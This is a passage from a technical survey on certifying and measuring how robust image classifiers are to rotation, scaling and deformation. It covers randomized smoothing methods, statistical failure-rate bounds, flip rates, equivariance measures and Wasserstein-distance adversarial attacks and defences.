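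Blurring every image and blacking out its corners helps keep E small. Fischer and colleagues estimate E by drawing random angles β and using interval arithmetic to cover all permitted angles γ. If the bound can fail with probability ρ, they subtract ρ from p_A and add it to p_B. The nested votes require many runs of the network, with 2 million for one MNIST digit (200 rotations with 10,000 noisy versions each).

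In use, only the tilted image is available, but E should be calculated from the upright original, which is unknown. For norm bounds this makes no difference, because the distance from x to x′ equals the distance from x′ to x. For rotation, Fischer and colleagues calculate an interval for each pixel of every upright image that could have produced the tilted one, and bound the error for all of them. Interval arithmetic loses precision here, so E can become large. They tested this method on MNIST digits that an attack had rotated by up to 10 degrees, and for 81% of the attacked images they could guarantee that the smoothed classifier gives the original the same class.

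The results for photographs use weaker versions, which estimate E from images whose originals are known. On CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy was 37% for rotations of up to 10 degrees and 22% for rotations of up to 30 degrees. On ImageNet, it was 16% for 30 degrees, but only against an attacker who picks rotations at random, because covering all angles took too much computation. All these guarantees have a failure probability of 0.01. These figures come from a corrected edition of the work, because a programming error affected those in the conference version.

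### Many small norm balls along the curve

*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) uses only pixel noise for rotation and scaling. This noise certifies a small L2 radius, so the method repeats the certification at many points, and the overlapping L2 balls can cover the whole curve of rotated copies.

1. The program rotates the image to N evenly spaced angles in the range.
2. At each angle it adds pixel noise, takes a vote and calculates the L2 radius. R is the smallest of these radii.
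3. It calculates a number M such that every rotated copy in the range lies within an L2 distance of M from one of the N tested copies.
4. If the same class wins at all N angles and M is below R, the smoothed classifier gives that class at every angle in the range.

For the white bar near its upright position, a radius of 0.64 would allow gaps of almost 2 degrees between tested angles. Photographs have many more edges and need a finer grid. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues used 556 angles.

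M has to hold for all the angles in between, so the method places about 200 further points in each gap and uses a Lipschitz constant to limit what can happen between those points, as DeepG does for single pixels. This second grid requires only comparing images with each other, not running the network. Without it, the program would have to take a vote at more than 100,000 angles.

Each vote uses up to 10,000 noisy copies, but the program stops sampling at an angle as soon as the radius there is certain to exceed M, and it stops testing the image at the first angle that fails. The probability of a false guarantee is 0.001. Testing hundreds of angles does not multiply this risk, because a false guarantee requires a statistical error at the angle where the radius is too small.

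With 500 test images per dataset, TSS reached a certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 70.6% for rotations of up to 10 degrees, 63.6% for up to 30 degrees and 58.8% for zoom factors from 0.7 to 1.3. Li and colleagues also ran DeepG on the 30-degree and zoom ranges, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and it certified 10.6% for rotation and nothing for scaling. On ImageNet, TSS reached 30.4% for rotations of up to 30 degrees and 26.4% for the same zoom factors. None of the deterministic tools in the comparison could handle these two ranges on ImageNet with bilinear interpolation.

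With pixel noise, unlike noise on the angle, any part of the radius that the gaps leave unused also protects against other changes. Li and colleagues certified 26.6% of the ImageNet pictures against rotation by up to 30 degrees combined with a brightness change of up to 20% and an arbitrary pixel change with an L2 norm of up to 0.05. They did not combine rotation with scaling.

The noise also costs accuracy, as their ImageNet results for three noise levels show. The ordinary network classified 74.4% of the unchanged pictures correctly.

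| Noise σ | Certified, rotation ±30° (%) | Unchanged images, rotation model (%) | Certified, zoom 0.7 to 1.3 (%) | Unchanged images, scaling model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9.8 | 55.6 | 7.2 | 58.8 |
| 0.5 | 30.4 | 46.2 | 26.4 | 50.8 |
| 1.0 | 20.0 | 32.2 | 17.4 | 33.8 |

The noise must be strong enough to give radii that cover the gaps, but strong noise obscures the image. Training the base classifier on noisy images reduces the resulting loss of accuracy. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) still identifies the base classifier's poor handling of noise as the reason smoothed classifiers tend to perform badly.

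### Noise on the positions of pixels

*DeformRS* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2021) adds the noise to the positions from which the program reads pixel values. In the most general form, every pixel gets its own random displacement. The guarantee then covers any deformation, including rotation and scaling, whose displacements together have a small enough L2 norm. But uniformly shifting a 32 by 32 pixel image by 2 pixels gives a norm of 64, because it moves 1,024 pixels. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy had fallen to 60% at a norm of 2, which corresponds to a uniform shift of about 0.06 pixels.

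A second form adds the noise to the angle or zoom factor, which avoids the interpolation error altogether. The program adds the random angle to the existing one before reading the pixel values from the original image, so it interpolates only once.

For rotation, Alfarra and colleagues draw the angle uniformly between −λ and λ. If the image rotates by δ, a fraction δ/(2λ) of the angles drops out at one end of the range and an equal fraction enters at the other. At worst, all the copies that drop out had voted for the winner and all the new ones vote for the runner-up, which reduces the winner's lead, p_A − p_B, by δ/λ. The answer therefore holds for rotations below λ(p_A − p_B). With vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and λ = 30 degrees, this limit is 24 degrees.

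With 100,000 copies per image and a failure probability of 0.001, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 91.8% for rotations of up to 10 degrees and 90.3% for zoom factors from 0.8 to 1.2. On ImageNet, it is 39.0% for the same rotations and 42.8% for zoom factors from 0.85 to 1.15.

These figures are for an easier problem than those of TSS. The guarantee assumes that the program has the original image and that an attacker can alter only the rotation angle the program uses. With a tilted camera, the pixels have already changed before the program receives them, and rotating them again brings back the interpolation error. Alfarra and colleagues say their results are not directly comparable with those of Li and colleagues or Fischer and colleagues, because the attacker differs.

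The range of the noise also explains part of the success. Alfarra and colleagues tried values of λ up to 180 degrees and report the best result. At 180 degrees, a lead of 6 percentage points is enough to certify a radius of 10 degrees. The copies then cover the full circle whatever the picture's starting angle, so the vote would be the same for every rotation even if the base classifier were useless. The vote also cannot distinguish a 6 from a 9 of the same shape.

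DeformRS does cover the combination that the deterministic tests left out. A transformation that rotates, scales and shifts an image has six numbers, four for the matrix and two for the shift, and Gaussian noise on all six gives one radius for them together. If positions run from −1 to 1 across the image, a rotation by θ with zoom factor κ and shifts t₁ and t₂ lies at a distance of

√(2 + 2κ² − 4κ cos θ + t₁² + t₂²)

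from the unchanged image. Rotations of up to 10 degrees, zoom factors from 0.8 to 1.2 and shifts of up to 5 pixels on CIFAR-10 all lie within 0.503. The certified accuracy at this radius was 50.4%.

### Surrogate networks and moving cameras

Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, replace the transformation with a neural network that imitates it. This surrogate computes H(F₁(θ) + F₂(x)), where F₁ processes the parameter, F₂ processes the image and H turns their sum into the transformed image. Because the parameter enters through an addition, noise added at the same point behaves almost like noise on a parameter that composes. The program draws noise for the parameter with standard deviation σ₁ and extra noise for the sum with standard deviation σ₂. When F₁ is linear with matrix A₁, the radius is

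R = (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)) / (2M*)

where M* is the largest value of √(1/σ₁² + D²/σ₂²) over the permitted parameters. D measures how far the surrogate is from composing exactly, as the norm of the difference between A₁ and the rate at which F₂ of the transformed image changes with the parameter. If D is zero, M* is 1/σ₁ and the ordinary radius returns. If D is 1 and the two noise levels are equal, the radius shrinks by a factor of √2.

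The surrogate also differs from the real transformation. If the difference is always below ε, Hao and colleagues prove that the true radius is at least R(1 − Aε), where A depends on the surrogate but not on the classifier. The guarantee therefore requires a bound on the difference that holds for every parameter in the range, and a small average training error is not enough. On CIFAR-10 the method certified 65.6% for rotations of up to 10 degrees and 54.3% for scaling by up to 30%, slightly less than TSS. The method is mainly useful for effects such as zoom blur, which have no convenient formula.

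Smoothing over camera motion applies the same idea by adding noise to the camera's position or direction. Physical movements compose exactly, since turning a camera by 2 degrees and then by 3 about the same axis is the same as turning it by 5. If a program could produce the view from every nearby position, the guarantee would hold within a radius measured in degrees or centimetres. One photograph is enough to calculate where each point moves when the camera only turns, because the new position does not depend on the point's distance. If the camera moves sideways, the program also needs a three-dimensional model of the scene, unless the scene is flat. Interpolation and padding remain a problem whenever the copies come from a single photograph.

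### The price of the guarantee

The table lists the certified accuracies, which date from 2020 to 2022. They show what the methods could prove for networks of that time and are not estimates for current vision models.

| Method | CIFAR-10, rotation (%) | CIFAR-10, scaling (%) | ImageNet, rotation (%) | ImageNet, scaling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer and colleagues | 37 (±10°), 22 (±30°) | – | 16 (±30°, random attacks only) | – |
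| TSS | 70.6 (±10°), 63.6 (±30°) | 58.8 (0.7 to 1.3) | 30.4 (±30°) | 26.4 (0.7 to 1.3) |
| DeformRS (easier setting) | 91.8 (±10°) | 90.3 (0.8 to 1.2) | 39.0 (±10°) | 42.8 (0.85 to 1.15) |
| GSmooth | 65.6 (±10°) | 54.3 (0.7 to 1.3) | – | – |

The strongest argument for smoothing is that it works on large networks. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still calls it the state of the art in robustness certification for this reason and because it does not depend on the network's architecture. Its advantage over deterministic proofs is clearest for image scaling, where the proofs for CIFAR-10 covered zoom factors within 1% of the original size, while TSS covers 30%.

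However, the guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier. *Position* (2025), a critique of how much security certificates provide, makes the same point about the method in general. A vote share of 0.9 means that the base classifier gave a different answer on a tenth of the copies. With Gaussian noise on the angle, it could be wrong on the picture rotated by 1 degree, or even on the unrotated picture, while the vote is guaranteed for rotations up to 12.8 degrees. Certifying the vote and then using the base network alone to save time therefore provides no guarantee.

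The vote is also not always better than the network it replaces. Li and colleagues attacked ordinary networks and their own smoothed ones with random and gradient-based searches. On CIFAR-10 with rotations of up to 30 degrees, accuracy under attack was 21.4% for the ordinary network and 69.4% for the smoothed one, although training on altered images may account for part of the difference. On ImageNet with zoom factors from 0.7 to 1.3, it was 49.8% for the ordinary network and only 36.4% for the smoothed one. The searches may have missed failures of the ordinary network, but for this range voting probably loses more correct answers than it protects.

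Durand and colleagues regard statistical guarantees as weaker than formal verification. Still, a failure probability of 0.001 per image allows an average of at most 0.5 false guarantees over 500 test images, which hardly affects certified accuracy. Finite samples also cause a problem when the system is running. The radius applies to the vote over all possible copies, and near its edge the winner's true share may be barely above one half. A vote among 1,000 copies can then pick another class by chance, or the program may have to abstain.

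The main practical limit is the number of network runs. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* reports that a certificate usually requires tens or hundreds of thousands of copies. TSS took 200 to 2,000 seconds per ImageNet picture on one graphics processor. A certificate can wait until after the test, but every new picture needs a vote. Even without a guarantee, the vote among 1,000 rotated copies took Fischer and colleagues more than 5 seconds per ImageNet picture, which is too slow for a car or an aircraft on approach.

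## Failure rates and rates of change under typical transformations

Running a network on many randomly rotated copies of a picture also shows how often rotation changes its answer. Developers can estimate this failure rate before the network goes into use, without taking a vote or changing the network.

### Counting failures

Let the transformation parameter κ follow a distribution p, such as all angles from −30 to 30 degrees with equal probability. The failure rate of image x with correct class y is

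F(x) = probability that f(g_x(κ)) ≠ y for a random κ from p

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, propose measuring robustness by the probability of failure. They argue that once a counterexample exists, verification doesn't show whether failures are common or rare, and that some risk is acceptable in most applications.

If none of n random rotations of one image changes the network's answer, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, the same limit as for n randomly drawn digits without a failure. For 3,000 rotations, this limit is about 0.1%. One failure raises it to 0.16%, and three failures raise it to 0.26%. To support a rate below one in a million, a tester needs 3 million runs without a failure.

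The failure rate depends heavily on the distribution of rotation angles. The table shows the failure rate of a network that misclassifies an image at every rotation between 20 and 30 degrees, in either direction, and at no other angle.

| Distribution of the angle | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Uniform from −30 to 30 degrees | 33% |
| Uniform over the full circle | 5.6% |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 10 degrees | 4.3% |
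| Gaussian, standard deviation 5 degrees | 0.006% |

This network looks better under both a wider and a narrower distribution than under the first one. For scaling, the failure rate also depends on how the zoom factors are distributed within a fixed range. If a network fails only at zoom factors κ below 0.6, its failure rate between 0.5 and 2 is 6.7% when all values of κ are equally likely and 13% when all values of ln κ are equally likely. The distribution should be based on the intended use, as should the range in a proof.

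A low average failure rate can also hide conditions under which a network always fails. Suppose a network misclassifies every test image rotated by between 12 and 12.1 degrees and none at other angles. With uniform angles from −30 to 30 degrees, its failure rate is only 0.17%. But if a bent bracket holds the camera at 12.05 degrees, the network misclassifies every picture. Webb and colleagues point out that failures can even have probability zero under the chosen distribution. A phone photo stored sideways is rotated by exactly 90 degrees, and a uniform random angle practically never takes this value. They also concede that the nearest counterexample may matter more than the failure rate when an attacker chooses the input.

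### Accepting a small share of failures

Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend (2022), in *PRoA*, certify an image if at most a share τ of the transformations in a range can change the answer. They usually set τ to 5%. Their program draws transformations one at a time and stops as soon as it can decide. Ordinary confidence limits don't allow this, because someone who checks after every draw is likely to find a favourable moment by chance. PRoA therefore uses a wider margin of error, which holds for all sample sizes n at once:

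ε(n) = √((0.6 · ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + ln(24/δ)/1.8) / n)

Here δ is the permitted probability of a wrong decision. The program certifies the image if the share of harmless draws minus ε is at least 1 − τ, and rejects it if the share plus ε is below 1 − τ. This flexibility requires many more draws. At τ = 5% and δ = 0.0001, certifying an image with no failures takes about 3,800 draws. A tester who fixes the number of draws in advance needs only 180, since 0.95¹⁸⁰ is just below 0.0001.

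PRoA is also stricter than a count of changed answers. A draw passes only if every class probability changes by less than d, half the gap between the original image's two highest probabilities. If these are 0.9 and 0.05, d is 0.425. If a draw lowers the top probability to 0.4 and the other nine classes share the rest equally, the answer stays the same, but PRoA counts a failure because the top probability fell by 0.5, more than d.

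The table gives results for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and two versions of a ResNet18, one with standard training and one trained to resist pixel changes. All figures are percentages, and δ = 0.0001.

| Training and range | Correct under random draws | Certified by PRoA | Correct at every grid point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, rotation ±35° | 76.8 | 32.0 | 26.9 |
| Standard, scaling ±30% | 86.9 | 67.1 | 45.4 |
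| Pixel changes, rotation ±35° | 74.5 | 15.4 | 16.5 |
| Pixel changes, scaling ±30% | 74.4 | 35.9 | 34.4 |

Random rotations separate the two networks by only 2 points, the grid search by 10, and PRoA by 17. For the standard network under scaling, the share of images that PRoA certifies is 22 points higher than the share that remain correct under the grid search, so many images that fail at some zoom factor probably fail at less than 5% of zoom factors. For rotation, the difference is only 5 points, so most of the vulnerable images either fail at a larger share of angles or fail PRoA's stricter test.

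Because the program needs only the network's outputs, it works for large models. For four ImageNet classifiers under rotation, with δ = 10⁻¹⁰, it ran the network 5,000 to 8,000 times per picture on average, which took 6 to 50 seconds.

### Failures too rare to count

Webb and colleagues estimate very low failure rates with multi-level splitting, a method that breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For rotation and scaling, it would work as follows:

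1. Draw 10,000 random transformations. For each, calculate the lead of the strongest wrong class over the correct one, which is negative as long as the answer is correct.
2. Keep the 10% with the highest values. The lowest value among them becomes the threshold.
3. Duplicate the kept transformations until there are 10,000 again. Move each one by many small random steps and undo every step that takes it below the threshold.
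4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the threshold reaches zero, then measure what share of the last group are failures.

The failure rate is the product of the shares kept in each round and the share of failures in the last group. If ten rounds each keep 10%, and 40% of the last group are failures, the rate is 4 × 10⁻¹¹. Plain sampling would need about 75 billion draws to have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

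Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. The network violated 172 of the 500 properties it should satisfy. Splitting found violations of all 172, typically in 3 seconds, while plain sampling with 10 billion draws typically took 3 minutes and missed the violations of eight properties. They did not test rotation or scaling. A fine grid is simpler for a single angle, so splitting would be more useful when angle, zoom, camera position and lighting all vary together. Engstrom and colleagues found separate peaks in the loss, which could be an obstacle because small steps rarely lead from one peak to another.

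Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues (2021), in *CC-Cert*, use a formula to extrapolate from a small sample to rare failures. If Z is the largest change in any class probability, and d is again half the gap between the top two, the answer can change only if Z is at least d. The Chernoff–Cramér bound limits the probability of this:

P(Z ≥ d) ≤ E(e^{tZ}) / e^{td} for every t > 0

E stands for the average over all transformations. CC-Cert estimates it from 200 random transformations and picks the t that gives the lowest bound. It repeats this 30 times, takes the highest of the 30 bounds and divides it by 0.9 as a safety margin. CC-Cert can report a failure rate below 10⁻¹⁰ after 6,000 network runs, whereas establishing the same rate by counting failures would take about 30 billion runs without a failure.

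The method saves these runs by assuming that e^{tZ} varies moderately, with a standard deviation about as large as its mean. A narrow range of harmful angles violates this assumption, and the sample may miss that range. Suppose d is 0.4, and Z is 0.9 in one ten-thousandth of the full range of angles and 0.01 elsewhere. The 6,000 draws have a 55% chance of missing the harmful angles. If they do, the bound calculated at t = 100 is about 10⁻¹⁷, although the true failure rate is 10⁻⁴.

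For scaling combined with a change in brightness, CC-Cert bounded the failure rate below 10⁻¹⁰ for 10.4% of 500 CIFAR-10 images, but only 10.2% were classified correctly at every point of a coarse grid. If both figures refer to the same images, at least one image with a bound below 10⁻¹⁰ was misclassified at a grid point. In most of the tests, CC-Cert's bounds gave more conservative results than the grid. For rotations of up to 10 degrees, 73.4% of images were classified correctly at every grid point, and CC-Cert bounded the failure rate below 10⁻⁴ for 71.0%. *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization* (2026) uses CC-Cert to evaluate compressed networks.

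### Accuracy curves and flip rates

An accuracy curve shows the share of test images that a network classifies correctly at each angle or zoom factor. It is more useful than a single failure rate because readers can weight the angles for their own application. It would also show the failure at 12 degrees if the tester included an angle between 12 and 12.1 degrees. But it doesn't show when different images fail at different angles. If each of 60 images fails at a different one of 60 angles, the curve is flat at 98.3%, but worst-case accuracy is zero.

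The spacing of the measurements also matters. Pooling layers, for example, reduce an image's resolution, often by keeping only the largest value in each small window. If the windows are two pixels wide, the white bar in the middle of the 24-pixel image lies half in one window and half in the next, so two windows output 1 in each row of the bar. After a shift of one pixel, the bar fits into a single window, and only that window outputs 1. After a shift of two pixels, two windows output 1 again, so measuring only at every second pixel would miss the change.

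In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) found that a small MNIST network's accuracy peaked when the shift was a multiple of the window width and dropped in between. This happened even though the network averaged its features over the whole image, which was meant to make it invariant to shifts. Measuring accuracy only at every second pixel would have missed the drops for windows two pixels wide.

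Alabau-Bosque and colleagues added such averaging to VGG-16 and tested it on ImageNet pictures. The average loss of accuracy from shifts of up to 50 pixels fell from 9 percentage points to 5. But the accuracy of both the original and the modified networks declined steadily as rotation increased from 0 to 20 degrees.

ImageNet-P, a benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), tests how steady a network's answers are. It contains short sequences in which a picture changes a little from frame to frame, including sequences of rotation and of scaling. For m sequences of n frames, the flip probability is

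FP = (number of neighbouring frames with different answers) / (m · (n − 1))

The flip rate is a network's flip probability, the share of consecutive frame pairs on which its prediction changes, divided by that of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. The measure does not use the correct class. In a sequence of 31 frames, a network that gives the right answer for the first 15 and the same wrong answer for the other 16 flips only once, so its flip probability is 3.3%. A network that is also right on 15 frames, but alternates between the right answer and a wrong one, has a flip probability of 100%. The flip rate therefore suits video, where flickering answers are a problem in themselves, but it has to be read together with accuracy.

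### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on vision transformers mostly reports average accuracy over transformed copies of the test set. In *Geometrically Constrained and Token-Based Probabilistic Spatial Transformers*, Schmidt, Siegl and colleagues (2025) tested a vision transformer fine-tuned on handwritten digits. It classified 98.87% of the upright digits correctly but only 52.95% of the rotated ones. They then added a module that estimates how an image has been transformed and reverses the transformation before classification. Accuracy rose to 96.10% on the rotated digits but fell by about 2 percentage points on the upright ones.

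The correction also introduced some errors that the average does not show. Among the rotated copies of the digit 2, it fixed 4,510 of 4,991 wrong answers but made 372 of 4,297 right answers wrong. Accuracy on these copies still rose from 46% to 91%.

The gap was smaller for photographs of European moths. Schmidt and colleagues rotated the photographs by any angle, shrank them to as little as 75% of their size and sheared them. A Swin transformer classified 90.2% of these images correctly after ordinary training, 95.1% after training on transformed images and up to 96.5% with the correction module. Much of the difference between the two tests may arise because moths photographed from above have no natural upright position, while the digits in the other test were upright during training.

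Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) observed in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* that flipping or rotating an image can shift the regions a classifier relies on from the object to something else, even when the predicted class stays the same. They trained networks to keep using the corresponding regions. On ImageNet, this raised average accuracy on transformed images by 0.55 points for a ResNet-50 and 0.33 for ConvNeXt-B, a more recent convolutional network, and lowered accuracy on unchanged images by at most 0.30 points. Gains this small would matter little for most uses, and the average doesn't show whether accuracy improved at the worst angles.

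*RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tested whether multimodal models, which process text and images together, can tell how far a picture has been rotated. It used 350 photographs turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Most models recognised upright pictures and some recognised upside-down ones, but none could reliably distinguish 90 from 270 degrees. The models included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer ones have since overtaken. Identifying the angle is a different ability from resilience. A resilient model gives the same name to an object however the picture is turned, and it could do this for every object and still fail RotBench.

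### The rate of change at the original image

Instead of sampling large rotations, one can measure how quickly the output starts to change when the image begins to turn. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, use the formula

Lf(x) = limit of (T₋ₜ f(T_t x) − f(x)) / t as t approaches 0

T_t rotates the input by the angle t, and T₋ₜ rotates the output back. If the output is an image, such as a map of which pixels belong to a road, the formula measures departures from equivariance. Class probabilities have no orientation to reverse, so a classifier's Lf(x) is the rate at which each probability changes with the angle. The local equivariance error (LEE) is the squared length of Lf(x) divided by the number of outputs, averaged over the test images.

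Gruver and colleagues calculate the derivative by automatic differentiation, but two runs of the network are enough to approximate it. Suppose a classifier with three classes outputs (0.71, 0.195, 0.095) when the image is rotated by −0.01 radians and (0.69, 0.205, 0.105) at +0.01 radians. Dividing the differences by 0.02 gives rates of −1, 0.5 and 0.5 per radian. Their squares add up to 1.5, and dividing by the three classes gives 0.5, which is this image's contribution to the average.

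Gruver and colleagues measured the local equivariance error of 410 ImageNet classifiers. More accurate models had lower errors for shifts, rotation and shear. At equal accuracy, convolutional networks were no better than vision transformers, even though convolutional networks are meant to be equivariant to shifts. Larger models, more training data and better training methods reduced the error more than BlurPool, a filter designed to reduce it. Errors were higher on test images than on training images, and higher still on medical images unlike the training data. *Local Equivariance Error-Based Metrics for Evaluating Sampling-Frequency-Independent Property of Neural Network* (2025) builds on the same measure to test how networks handle changes in sampling frequency.

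If Lf(x) were zero for every input, the network would be invariant to all rotations, because a large rotation is a series of tiny ones. But a low value on test images is weak evidence of invariance to larger rotations. Confidence can also distort the value, because softmax flattens near 1. Suppose two binary classifiers are tested on an upright image. In the first, the predicted class leads by 10 logits and loses 1 per degree of rotation, so the prediction changes at 10 degrees. In the second, it leads by 1 logit and loses 0.05 per degree, so the prediction changes at 20 degrees. The first classifier's probabilities initially change more than 200 times as slowly, although it tolerates half as much rotation. Since accurate networks are often confident, this effect may account for part of the link between LEE and accuracy.

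The derivative also depends on interpolation. With bilinear interpolation, the black pixel just to the right of the white bar brightens by 1 per pixel of movement when the bar moves right, but stays black when the bar moves left. Its rate of change at the starting position is therefore 1 if measured with a shift to the right, 0 with a shift to the left, and 0.5 with a difference taken on both sides.

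### Stability relative to noise

Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, avoid this problem by moving the image content by about one pixel, where the choice of interpolation no longer matters much. They use random smooth deformations, which stretch and squeeze the picture like a rubber sheet with a fixed border. The horizontal displacement at position (u, v), with both coordinates running from 0 to 1, is

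τ_u = Σ C_ij · sin(iπu) · sin(jπv)

and the vertical displacement has the same form. The C_ij are random Gaussian numbers with variance T/(i² + j²), where T sets the strength of the deformation. A cutoff on i² + j² removes the finest ripples.

The relative stability compares the effect of these deformations with that of random pixel noise η of the same L2 size:

R_f = (typical ‖f(τx) − f(x)‖²) / (typical ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖²)

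"Typical" means the median over images and random draws. If deformations change the output by a squared distance of 0.02 and noise changes it by 0.5, R_f is 0.02/0.5 = 0.04.

Before training, R_f was close to 1 for all the networks tested, so they were as sensitive to deformations as to noise. Training lowered R_f to between 0.01 and 0.1 for modern convolutional networks but raised it for a simple fully connected one. Across 15 architectures trained on CIFAR-10, the test error was about 0.2 · √R_f, which gives 2% at R_f = 0.01 and 20% at R_f = 1. The correlation was 0.97. Stability to deformations alone, not divided by stability to noise, did not correlate strongly with the error.

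This makes R_f a good indicator of accuracy but a doubtful measure of resilience, because a network can halve its R_f by becoming twice as sensitive to noise, without becoming more stable under deformations. The deformations also keep the image border fixed, which excludes rotating or scaling the whole image, so a network with a low R_f may still fail on rotated or scaled images.

### Equivariant networks on a pixel grid

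A network designed to be equivariant should score zero on these measures, but it usually doesn't on a pixel grid. Quarter turns are an exception because they move every pixel of a square image exactly onto another one. Rotations by all other angles require values between the pixels, which the grid does not fully determine.

The underlying problem is aliasing, in which detail too fine for the grid appears as a coarser pattern. A row of eight pixels can represent waves of up to four cycles. A wave with five cycles gives these pixels the same values as one with three. If the scene moves half a pixel to the right, the apparent three-cycle wave moves 0.83 pixels to the left, much as wagon wheels in films seem to turn backwards. A network that receives these values can't recover the true movement from them.

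Aliasing also arises inside the network. ReLU cuts a smooth wave off at zero, and the resulting corners contain detail too fine for the grid. Layers that reduce resolution also cause aliasing. Gruver and colleagues traced the error through the layers of several networks and found that much of it came from these two sources. In a ResNet-50, each layer's share of the error was almost the same for shifts, rotation and scaling, which is evidence that aliasing is the common cause.

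*Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations* measured the average failure rate of equivariant networks under rotations of up to 10 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels, counting only images that the network had classified correctly before the transformation. G-CNN and G-ResNet are exactly equivariant only to quarter turns and reflections, while the filters of H-Net and OR-ResNet are designed to handle other angles as well.

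| Images | Network | Rotation (%) | Shifts (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 1.2 | 2.6 | 6.2 |
| MNIST | G-CNN | 0.9 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| MNIST | H-Net | 4.8 | 17.6 | 20.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-44 | 77.9 | 88.8 | 88.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | G-ResNet | 52.1 | 66.5 | 70.1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 6.5 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| ImageNet | OR-ResNet-18 | 5.4 | 4.3 | 5.7 |

The CIFAR-10 rates are suspiciously high. Engstrom and colleagues' standard network still classified 60.9% of images correctly under random rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts. The ordinary ResNet-44 also had failure rates below 20% for every picture of a bird, which the paper attributes to nearly invariant features for this class. A simpler explanation is that the network classified most transformed pictures as birds, whatever they showed. With ten equally common classes, this would give an average failure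 rate near 90%, close to the measured 88.4%. If so, an error in preparing the images may have caused many of the failures, and the G-ResNet's advantage on CIFAR-10 is uncertain. On MNIST and ImageNet, the gains under rotation are small.

Training can achieve much of what these equivariant designs are meant to achieve. Gruver and colleagues fine-tuned a large pretrained vision transformer on MNIST digits rotated by any angle, and its test error was 1.14%. Published errors on the same data are 2.28% for the G-CNN, 1.69% for the H-Net and 0.68% for the E(2)-CNN, a later equivariant design.

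## Distances between images that count a rotation as small

A perturbation bound fails for rotation because of the norm it uses to measure the change. One can still look for the largest harmless change, but measure it with a distance that grows as the image content moves.

### The work of moving intensity

The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, treats pixel values as heaps of sand. It is the least work that turns the heaps of one image into those of another, where work is the amount moved times the distance. If Π_ij is the amount that moves from pixel i of image x to pixel j of image x′, and C_ij is the distance between the two pixels, then

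W(x, x′) = min Σ_i Σ_j Π_ij · C_ij

The amounts that leave pixel i must add up to x_i, and those that arrive at pixel j must add up to x′_j. Dividing W by the total intensity gives the average distance travelled, in pixels.

Shifting the white bar by 1 pixel gives a distance of 1 per unit of intensity, and shifting it by 8 pixels gives 8, so the distance does not saturate. Rotating the bar by 5.7 degrees gives about 0.5. Laying it on its side gives 6.4, more than three times the distance for a 2-pixel shift, whereas L1 and L2 are larger for the shift.

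Scaling is a problem because the definition requires both images to have the same total intensity. Enlarging the bar by 10% raises its total from 40 to 50, and rearranging sand cannot change the total. Dividing each image by its own total solves this, and the distance between the original and enlarged bars is then a little over 0.5. But the division also makes the distance between an image and a dimmed copy of it zero.

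Wong, Schmidt and Kolter used this normalised version for an attack in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019). The attack repeatedly changes the image in the direction that most increases the network's loss, then projects the result back to a nearby image within the permitted distance. The projection takes the most computation, since a plan for an MNIST digit has 784², or about 615,000, entries. They reduced the computation by letting intensity move only within a window of 5 by 5 pixels and by solving a smoothed version of the problem, which mostly involves rescaling the plan's rows and columns repeatedly. At a radius of 0.1, equivalent to moving 10% of the intensity by one pixel, the attack reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%. A network trained against the attack kept 76% accuracy.

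Two groups soon found faults in this method. In *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020) divided all pixel values by 30. The normalised distance between the original and dimmed images is zero, yet the MNIST network that Wong and colleagues had trained to resist their own attack misclassified 86% of the dimmed test images. Hu and colleagues therefore require the total intensity to stay the same and every pixel to remain between 0 and 1. These requirements rule out dimming, but also enlarging the bar.

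The original attack was also weak. Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, tested the smoothed projection on random data. It should have returned points at a distance of 0.5, but they lay between 0.27 and 0.44, so the attack did not search the full distance it was allowed. With an exact projection, accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.005 was 3.4%, compared with 85.7% for the original attack and settings. Hu and colleagues instead strengthened the attack by using larger steps and a different gradient rule. Against the MNIST network trained by Wong and colleagues, at a radius of about 0.26, their version reduced accuracy to 8%, compared with 91% for the original.

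Hu and colleagues also measured what ordinary movements of MNIST digits cost on average. Shifts are in per cent of the image width.

| Change | L2 | Wasserstein (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Shift by 5% | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| Shift by 10% | 8.1 | 2.2 |
| Shift by 20% | 10.3 | 4.2 |
| Rotation by 5° | 3.7 | 0.5 |
| Rotation by 10° | 5.4 | 0.8 |
| Rotation by 20° | 7.8 | 1.5 |

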